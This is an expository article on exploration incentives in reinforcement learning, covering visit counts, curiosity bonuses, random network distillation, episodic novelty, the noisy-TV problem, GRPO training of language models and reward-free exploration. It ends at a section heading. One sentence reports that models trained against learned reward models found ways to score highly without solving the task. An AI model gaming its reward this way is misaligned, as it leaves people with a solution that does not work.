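# Exploration incentives in reinforcement learning and how far they generalise

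## Exploration, reward and transfer: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment: a maze, a video game, a robot's surroundings, a folder of software. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, very often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a set of probabilities over the actions open to it in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

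$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum). Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The task reward is the reward the designer specifies for the job to be done.

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this distinguishes it from a program that learns from a fixed dataset, because an agent that has visited only a small part of its environment can only make decisions suited to that part. At every step, the agent therefore chooses between exploitation, taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploration, trying another action in case it is better. If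 it finds a reward of 1 near the start and keeps returning to it, it may never discover a reward of 10 two rooms away, though it will collect little of either reward if it never stops exploring.

The simplest compromise is ε-greedy, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Amin and colleagues class this as undirected exploration, because the random actions don't depend on what the agent has already seen. Directed exploration uses that experience to steer the agent towards places it has rarely visited or actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

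### Why random trial fails when reward is rare

An agent must pass 20 junctions to reach the end of a corridor, going left or right at each. Only one choice is correct at each junction, a wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward is a 1 at the far end. An agent that chooses at random reaches the reward with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. After a thousand episodes, its chance of having seen the reward even once is about 0.1%. Adding ten more junctions multiplies the expected number of episodes by 1,024.

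Theorists call this construction the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show that a strategy that works tolerably for one-step choices becomes disastrous over many steps. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) likens this toy problem to a real benchmark, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make many correct moves in a row before scoring.

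The random agent's million failures are wasteful because they contain plenty of information that it doesn't use. With two options at each junction, a wrong turn reveals the right one. An agent that remembered the correct turns and repeated them before guessing at new junctions would guess wrong ten times on average and reach the end in about its eleventh episode. The task reward carries none of this information, because an episode that clears 19 junctions and one that fails at the first both return 0. Training on the task reward alone therefore favours neither.

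Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) built a harder version in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. Their agent starts in the top left cell of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest sits in the bottom right cell, and the agent can open it only by moving right at every step. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. An agent that only maximises its best current estimate never makes the trip, because the chest is worth zero on average and the moves right are penalised. With random moves added, it reaches the chest after on the order of $2^N$ episodes. For $N = 50$ that is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper's figure, "over a quintillion", is a mistake).

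An agent that values information also fails if it looks only one step ahead. Once it has learned which button means "right" in the first cell, it learns nothing immediately from pressing that button again and still receives a small penalty, so it stops. Exploration works if the agent counts the learning that an action makes possible several steps later, which Osband and colleagues call deep exploration. An agent that assumes there is treasure until it has seen otherwise needs at most $N$ episodes.

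### Paying the agent to explore

The standard remedy is to make trying things pay:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, b$$

The exploration bonus $b$ is extra reward for trying or seeing something, whether or not it helps with the task. The bonus coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. Some methods use only the bonus during exploration.

In the corridor example, suppose $b$ is 1 for each of the first hundred times the agent reaches a given junction and 0 afterwards, with $\beta = 0.1$. An episode that reaches the sixth junction now earns more than one that stops at the fifth, whereas both earned nothing without the bonus. Training therefore makes the choices that led to the sixth junction more likely, and later episodes explore from further along the corridor. Because the bonus is part of the return, the agent also has a reason to pass through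 five junctions that no longer give a bonus to reach one that does, which is the many-step planning the chest example requires.

The coefficient $\beta$ is hard to set. Suppose a side room off the corridor has 30 spots that are irrelevant to the task. At $\beta = 0.1$, touring the room earns a bonus of 3 per episode until the bonus wears off, which is three times the reward for the treasure at the end of the corridor. At $\beta = 0.01$, the tour earns only 0.3, but the bonus at each junction is then so small that a slight penalty for moving could cancel it. The equation does not determine the right value, which depends on the size of the task reward and on how much of the environment is irrelevant. Designers usually find it by tuning on the environments they happen to have.

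### What may carry over, and how far

Much of the field tests agents only in the environments where they were trained. In the classic Atari experiments, for example, researchers test an agent on the same game they trained it on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies often fail after even slight changes to the environment. They illustrate training and testing on different levels with Procgen, a set of games that generate levels from a random seed. The usual protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, then measures its zero-shot transfer, which is its return over the full range of levels without further training. The generalisation gap is the return on the training levels minus the return on the test levels. It needs to be read alongside the test score, because an agent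 that acts at random everywhere has a gap of zero.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that "generalisation" is underspecified without further assumptions, and that a method which improves it in some settings may well harm it in others. The term is even vaguer for exploration, because at least three different things might carry over. The first is the bonus formula, including its coefficient, which a designer can use to train a fresh agent in a new environment. The second is the trained policy, including its search habits. The third is the collected experience, a record of states, actions and outcomes from which a designer can later train a new policy.

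The distance matters as much. The nearest case is a new version of the same task, such as another maze with the same kind of goal. The next is a new task in the same environment, such as fetching a key in the same maze instead of finding the exit. The furthest is a new domain, meaning a family of tasks with its own observations, actions and rules, as when an agent trained on household text games has to repair software. (Kirk and colleagues use "domain" more loosely, for any shift in where the training and test settings come from, such as simulation to reality.) Combining this distinction with the previous one gives nine questions.

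| What carries over | New version of the same task | New task in the same environment | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus formula | Does the same bonus speed up training in another maze? | Does it still help when the goal is a key and not the exit? | Does a bonus tuned on mazes help an agent learn to repair software? |
| Trained policy | Does the agent search sensibly in a maze it has never seen? | Does it look for the key, or walk to the old exit? | Does a habit of searching rooms become a habit of searching files? |
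| Experience collected | Do records from some mazes help in another? | Can old records of this maze train an agent to fetch the key? | Do records from games contain anything of use for software? |

Each row needs a different experiment. To test a bonus formula, researchers have to train an agent again in the new setting, so they measure learning speed or final score, and the test can never be zero-shot. They can test a policy zero-shot or allow it a few tries. To test experience, they add the new task's reward to the old record and measure how good a policy they can train from it. That policy's quality depends heavily on coverage, the share of the environment's states, objects or facts that the agent reached.

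A good result in one cell is weak evidence of good results in neighbouring cells. For example, a bonus may lead an agent to explore every part of 200 training levels, but if the agent has memorised a route through each, its policy may be useless on level 201. Conversely, a policy may search unfamiliar mazes well even though the bonus that produced it would need retuning before anyone could train with it again.

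### Language models as agents

The terms above fit a language model quite well, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, the policy as the model and an episode as one complete response. When the model only writes an answer, the environment just appends the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response.

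The corridor problem also arises in reasoning. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the length of the reasoning. Pretraining on large amounts of text helps, because it makes a language model more likely to choose correctly than if it guessed at random. If the model makes each of 20 decisions correctly with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. With 200 decisions, it succeeds less than once in a billion attempts, so the exploration problem returns on longer tasks. The base model is the model as it was before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

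Much recent training bases rewards on answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, is the standard example. For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems the reward comes from running the code against prepared tests. There is also a smaller requirement for the output's format. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen models find ways to get high scores from them without solving the task. This training, applied to a base model without worked demonstrations, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

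The algorithm behind that result is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large model to predict how much reward to expect, and compare each answer with the prediction. GRPO saves that expense. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question (16 in DeepSeek-R1, 64 in DeepSeekMath) and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

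$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the rest less likely. With 4 correct answers out of 16, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With a single correct answer, that one gets +3.87, so a rare success pulls hard. With none, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the question gives no signal at all. A model that solves some problem 1% of the time will produce a correct answer in only about 15% of its groups of 16. GRPO can reinforce only what sampling turns up, which is why exploration matters for language models in the first place.

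How much sampling turns up depends partly on policy entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at the current point in the text. For two options at 50% each, $H$ is 0.69; at 99% and 1% it is 0.056. Training on rewards tends to push it down, because strengthening the answers that won concentrates probability on them, and a more concentrated policy then samples fewer alternatives. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logged it in one run of a search agent, where entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while the agent stopped exploring. The usual name for this is entropy collapse. High entropy is no proof of good exploration,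 though. A model can phrase one line of attack in a hundred ways, or produce gibberish, and score high on either count.

Researchers who want to know how much a model can reach, and not only what it does on a typical attempt, use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual estimator. Sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

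$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, there are 252 possible sets, of which 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. Treating each attempt as having a 20% chance of success gives $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. The estimator needs independent attempts and an $n$ fairly large relative to $k$, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for $k$ up to 100.

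Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger $k$. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every $k$, while a model that solves each problem half the time reaches 99.9% by $k = 10$. Variety helps at large $k$: for one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature (a setting that flattens the token probabilities) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. In mathematics, a larger $k$ also gives a model more chances to reach the correct number through bad reasoning. For this reason, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked some of the successful solutions by hand before using pass@k to compare trained models with their base models.

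### Four views on how to get exploration

Supporters of a fixed novelty bonus think that one formula, which gives a bonus for reaching states that are rare or hard to predict, will get an agent to the task's reward in most environments. Supporters of task-free exploration want the agent to cover its environment before it is given a task, so that the same experience can serve many tasks later. Researchers who prefer to reward information object that many novel states contain nothing for the agent to learn, so they would reward only what reduces its uncertainty about how the environment works. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning prefer not to write a bonus. They train the agent on many tasks in which exploring first leads to a higher return, so that it learns how to explore.

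## The case for a fixed novelty bonus

An agent can tell whether it has seen something before without knowing its task. A room is just as new whether the goal is to find a key, reach an exit or get a high score. Supporters of a fixed novelty bonus conclude that one formula, computed only from the agent's own experience, should help agents explore a maze, an Atari game or a simulated house. They also want to save labour. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that designing a detailed reward by hand for every environment does not scale.

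### Counting visits

The oldest such formula counts visits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a version that Strehl and Littman published in 2008:

$$\beta \, b(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

The count $N(s,a)$ goes up by one whenever the agent is in state $s$ and chooses action $a$, and it includes the current choice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first visit earns 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01.

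The square root comes from statistics. If an agent estimates an action's value from $N$ tries, its likely error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus is about as large as the mistake the agent could still be making. In environments small enough to list every state, this makes it possible to prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm with a faster-fading bonus of at most $\beta/N$ can have this guarantee. Over a hundred visits at $\beta = 0.1$, the square-root bonus adds up to about 1.86, while a bonus of $\beta/N$ adds up to only 0.52.

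Counting breaks down in large environments. Two Atari screens that differ by one pixel are different states, so the agent almost never sees the same state twice and nearly everything earns the full bonus. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is given the screens so far. Suppose the model gives a screen probability $\rho$ before the agent sees it and $\rho'$ straight afterwards. If these came from real counts, with $\hat{N}$ sightings among $\hat{n}$ screens, then $\rho = \hat{N}/\hat{n}$ and $\rho' = (\hat{N}+1)/(\hat{n}+1)$. Solving the two equations gives

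$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had evidently already learned from many similar screens.

Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking, in blocks of 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real visits, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had crossed 1,285 times and had spent about 140,000 frames at its starting position. The pseudo-counts ranked these two correctly but were only a fraction of the true counts. If a density model's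 counts are ten times too low, the bonus is about three times too large, so $\beta$ has to suit the density model as well as the game.

According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the density model must also never assign a screen a lower probability right after training on it, and it must learn more slowly as training goes on. A cruder alternative, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes to Tang and colleagues, maps each state to a short hash code and counts the codes, so states with the same code share a count.

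Pseudo-counts produced the first big advance on Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents had averaged close to zero. Within 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

### Paying for prediction errors

Another way to measure novelty is by prediction error. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent receives the model's error as a bonus. This error tends to be large where the agent has little experience, and it shrinks as the agent revisits those states.

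Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, argue that the bonus should depend only on things that the agent can control or that can affect it. If the agent instead earns a bonus for errors in predicting raw pixels, it will keep watching leaves in a breeze because it can never predict where each leaf will be, even though the leaves make no difference to it.

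Their method uses three networks. An encoder $\phi$ turns each screen into a list of 288 numbers, its features. An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess encourages the encoder to keep whatever reveals the agent's actions, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. Finally, a forward model predicts the next screen's features $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ from the current features and the action. The bonus is the squared error, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

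$$b_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested its bonus in VizDoom, a 3D game, where the game's only reward was 1 for finding a vest in a nine-room map. When the agent started in a distant room, 350 steps from the vest by the best route, it never succeeded without a bonus or with one based on predicting pixels. With a bonus based on predicting learned features, it achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, although there were only three runs per method.

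Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the forward model altogether. They create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This target network $f$ turns any screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits, and the bonus is its remaining error:

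$$b(s) = \big\lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \big\rVert^2$$

The target's outputs don't need to mean anything. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error can stand in for a count of similar past inputs. One trial trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the lower its error on new ones. In principle the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and its error would then no longer indicate novelty, but the trial showed that ordinary training does not do this.

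Two practical choices help the same formula work across games. The team divides the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns, which keeps its scale similar from game to game. They also count future bonuses past "game over". Otherwise, an agent attempting a risky jump towards a possible secret room would treat death as the loss of all future novelty, when it would only have to replay the familiar opening.

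The best-known result for the fixed bonus comes from random network distillation. The table shows average final scores on six Atari games with sparse rewards. The middle column shows scores for an otherwise identical agent with a forward-model bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
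| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In 2018, an agent trained with this bonus became the first to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One longer run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500. Agents trained on the bonus alone, with no task reward, consistently found more than half of the rooms. But the bonus did little or nothing to improve performance on Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!, so the results suggest that it often helps a great deal, but not in every game.

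Burda and colleagues report that their bonus handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To reach the last room, which is behind two doors, the agent must save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening nearer doors. The bonus is too small to make up for that loss. The researchers also noticed that once an agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often spent its time near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that this may be because such moments are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in its experience.

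### Novelty within one episode

All the bonuses described so far are global, which means they reward what is rare over the whole of training and fade as the agent gets used to its environment. A familiar corridor may be the only route to an unexplored wing, but once its novelty has gone, the agent has no incentive to walk down it. An episodic bonus rewards what is new within the current episode and resets when the episode ends, so the agent is rewarded for walking down the corridor in each new episode. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), the global bonus shrank greatly over training, while the episodic one stayed larger for most of it.

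Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combine the two. Their agent starts each episode with an empty memory and stores the features of every screen it sees, using the action-guessing encoder of Pathak and colleagues. At each step it finds the stored features nearest to the current ones and adds up their similarities, which gives an approximate count $n$ for the episode. The bonus is

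$$b_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

where $\alpha_t$ comes from random network distillation and is above 1 for screens that are unusual over the whole of training. As the global part fades, the multiplier settles at 1 and leaves the episodic part in place.

A bonus that never disappears could permanently distract the agent from its task. To avoid this, "Never Give Up" trains one network to follow 32 policies, which weight the bonus by coefficients from 0 to 0.3, and takes its scores from the policy with a coefficient of 0. The agent averaged 100,000 points on Private Eye and 8,400 on Pitfall!, where no earlier method had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features. However, its median score over all 57 Atari games was about 1,350% of the human level, against about 1,450% for the agent it builds on, which has no bonus. A version with a single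 policy and a fixed coefficient of 0.3 failed completely at Pong, a game that is easy without any bonus.

The coefficient also needed tuning. On the hard exploration games, a maximum of 0.3 gave better average results than 0.2 or 0.5, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the scale of the task reward.

Episodic counts have the same weakness as ordinary ones if no state ever recurs. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks whose levels change every episode. Each observation includes a clock, which makes it unique, so a leading method that counted whole observations failed. Counting the agent's position worked for navigation tasks but failed on tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. Counting the game's text messages had the opposite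 result. A designer who knew the task could pick the right thing to count, but a fixed bonus is meant to work without that knowledge.

Their solution, E3B, measures how far the features $x_t$ of the current state point in a direction that the episode has not yet covered:

$$b_t = x_t^{\top} C^{-1} x_t, \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{k<t} x_k x_k^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ accumulates the features seen so far in the episode, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that makes $C$ invertible. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and 99 earlier states all had features (1, 0). Then $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another state with features (1, 0) earns a bonus of 0.01, and a state with features (0, 1) earns 1. A state halfway between the two directions earns about 0.5. The bonus is "elliptical" because states with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse, stretched along the directions the agent has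 already covered. If each state has its own feature, the formula reduces to roughly one divided by the number of visits in the episode.

E3B learns its features by predicting the agent's actions, so its designers don't have to tell it to ignore the clock. The same unmodified algorithm had the best overall results on 16 MiniHack tasks covering navigation and skills. Henaff and colleagues also trained agents using only an exploration bonus in Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real interiors, and then placed them in houses they had never seen. The E3B agent revealed significantly more of each house than agents trained with random network distillation or the forward-model bonus. This result is good evidence for a fixed formula and also shows that a trained search habit can carry over to new versions of an environment.

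### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues was the broadest early test of the view. They trained agents with forward-model error as the only reward in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes, two simulated robot tasks and a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In some games, an agent can score highly with only a constant reward of 1 per step for staying alive, so an agent that had learned only to survive would look curious. Without the signal, dying just returns the agent to the start of the game, which it can already predict well, but agents still avoided dying.

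The study compared several kinds of features for the forward model. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from an untrained random network did surprisingly well, perhaps because they never change during training and Atari screens are simple. Agents using features learned by guessing actions scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents using random features. In Mario, a curious agent running 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels.

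Random play is easy to beat, and even the better agent failed to beat it in a quarter of the games. But it beat random play in the rest without receiving any information about the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because of how the games are designed. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points along the way. Game designers arrange their levels so that players who make progress see new things. If this explanation is right, the result depends partly on games being designed to entertain, and there is less reason to expect it in, say, a folder of software, where most unread files are irrelevant to any particular bug.

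A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to what a designer would do. The researchers added the curiosity bonus to the task reward in five Atari games with sparse rewards, using an untuned coefficient of 0.01, and scores improved in four. They describe this as preliminary. Controlled comparisons of different bonuses came later.

The study also tested whether training with curiosity helps an agent on new levels. The team trained agents with curiosity alone, first on Mario's Level 1-1 and then on Level 1-2 or Level 1-3, and compared them with agents that started from scratch on the new level. Because the agents kept training on the new level, the experiment measured faster learning rather than zero-shot transfer. On Level 1-2, agents with either kind of features had a clear head start. On Level 1-3, only those with learned features did, and their advantage was smaller.

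Pathak and colleagues had run the zero-shot test a year earlier, on a smaller scale. Their agent covered an average distance of 711 on Level 1, where it had trained. With no further training, it covered 319 on Level 3 but only 32 on Level 2. Further training on Level 2 raised that to 466, against 400 for an agent trained there from scratch for the same number of steps. On Level 3, further training reduced the agent's distance to 97. It had reached an obstacle it could not pass, and everything before that was already familiar, so its policy decayed with almost no bonus left to learn from.

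Both papers attribute the weaker transfer to a change of colours from day to night. However, they disagree about which level is set at night (Level 2 in the 2017 paper, Level 3 in the 2018 paper), so the explanation needs checking. The tests cover only two target levels from a single game, so they support at most the conclusions that curiosity can teach skills useful on a similar level and that learned features may help. The large-scale study calls for more analysis across many more environments.

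### The noisy TV

The best-known objection to novelty bonuses is a thought experiment in which a maze contains a television showing static. No two frames are alike and each is unpredictable, so an agent that seeks novelty or prediction error can keep watching forever. In a second version, the agent holds the remote control, and every press brings up a random picture.

The random-network paper separates several causes of prediction error. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, which is the novelty the designer wants to reward. But the outcome may also be random, the model may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find a good fit. Only errors caused by too few examples are certain to disappear with more experience. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a bonus mixing removable and irremovable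 uncertainty is not guaranteed to fade as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.

This also happens in practice, without a television. The forward-model agent that scored 400 on Montezuma's Revenge ended up oscillating between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at a doorway cannot predict whether one more step will take it through, and the prediction error there never goes away. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) saw an agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus learn to fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture. With no task reward, that agent covered less than half as much of the maze as an agent without any bonus. Removing the gun did not fix the problem, and the agent seems to have got stuck close to walls with interesting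 textures.

Plain counts do not stop an agent from seeking out noise, because every frame of static is a new state with a count of one. Pseudo-counts can fail too. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that in a simple environment, an agent maximising a pseudo-count bonus over a long enough run will choose to watch random symbols rather than make an inspection that would tell it something about its world.

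Features learned by guessing the agent's actions filter out only noise that the agent doesn't control. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the VizDoom image with white noise, their agent still achieved a perfect score, while one that predicted pixels struggled. The noise contained no information about the agent's actions, so the encoder could discard it. This fails when the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on what the agent does. The large-scale study tested this in a maze containing a television, with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both learned and random features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

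Random network distillation has a different defence, a target that always gives the same output for the same screen. This leaves nothing random to predict, so the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge stops being a trap once the agent knows both rooms. Static is harder to handle because each frame is still new to the predictor. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in the Random Disco Maze, where every piece of wall changes colour at random at every step. An agent trained with random network distillation learned not to walk into walls, which ended the episode, but it did not explore because stepping back and forth produced endless new colour patterns. Their own episodic bonus ignored the colours and led the agent to search each new maze branch by branch.

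Savinov and colleagues treat an observation as novel, and give a bonus for it, only if a trained network judges it to be more than a few steps from everything in the episode's memory. A new TV channel is one button press away from the old one, so it earns no bonus. The researchers tested this by covering a quarter of the agent's view with random pictures or static. With static, the agent's average score fell from 26.2 to 18.7 with their bonus, from 23.8 to 7.7 with Pathak and colleagues' bonus, and from 27.0 to 11.6 with no bonus. Since the score also fell without a bonus, much of the drop must come from the obstructed view and not from misplaced curiosity.

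A more recent comparison shows clearer differences between the methods. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and returns random numbers in place of its position and speed. The table gives coverage, the percentage of 100 regions of position and speed that the agent reached during training, averaged over five runs.

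| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Episodic bonus based on distance in time | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learned features gave almost the best coverage of any method in the quiet version and the worst in the noisy one, so testing only the quiet version would not have revealed the problem. The most robust method in the table, Hou and colleagues' own, rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. This is close to information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about how the environment works. Seven years after Burda and colleagues put a noisy television in a maze, Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around such televisions as an open problem.

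## The case for exploring without a task

A designer must know the task to add a novelty bonus to its reward, but often nobody knows the task yet. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers commonly revise a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and that retraining from scratch after every revision wastes data. A household robot has the same problem whenever its owner gives it a new job. Supporters of task-free exploration would have the agent explore first without a task reward, then reuse the resulting record of experience, set of skills or exploration policy. Without a task reward, there is also no bonus coefficient to set.

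### One record for any later reward

Jin and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records its states and actions, without receiving any reward. In the planning phase it can no longer act. It receives a reward function and has to compute a good policy from the record alone. (Amin and colleagues use "reward-free exploration" more loosely, for any method that ignores the task reward when choosing actions, including purely random choice.)

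The exploration algorithm generates its own rewards. For each state, it sets a reward of 1 for being there at a given step of the episode and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy for reaching that state. On arrival, the policy picks its action uniformly at random, so that the agent can observe what each action does. Once the agent has policies for all the states, it follows one drawn at random in each episode and records what happens. It uses this record to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A standard planning method can then use these estimates to find a good policy for any reward specified later.

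Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore these states. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step gives a reward of at most 1, and no policy reaches a certain state more than once in a million episodes. The rewards from that state onwards then add at most 0.0001 to the expected return.

The guarantee is strong. With high probability, the agent's policies come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary designs them after the exploration is over. The number of episodes needed is at most of the order of

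$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode (this leaves out logarithms and a lower-order term). Twice as many states means four times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the $S^2$ in the worst case, whereas learning a single reward known in advance takes a number of episodes that grows only with $S$. The difference arises because an agent with one known reward only needs to know how good an action's outcome is on average. An agent that has to be ready for every reward needs the probability of each of the $S$ possible outcomes.

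In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible task takes very roughly 1,000 times as many episodes as learning one known task. By the same rough count, it takes fewer episodes than training separately for each task only if there are more than about 1,000 tasks. Real environments may be much easier than the worst case, but the theory gives no reason to think that preparing for every task takes few episodes.

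The guarantee covers new tasks in the same environment, but not in a second maze where the same actions lead to different places. It also requires a list of all the states, which nobody has for an Atari game. Later theory replaces the list with features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are a weighted mix of $d$ known components, and its basic algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows with $d^2$ instead of $S^2$. With ten components, $d^2$ is 100 however many states there are, but somebody has to supply components for which the assumption is true. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) extends the same two-phase guarantee to broader classes of model.

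### Spreading visits evenly

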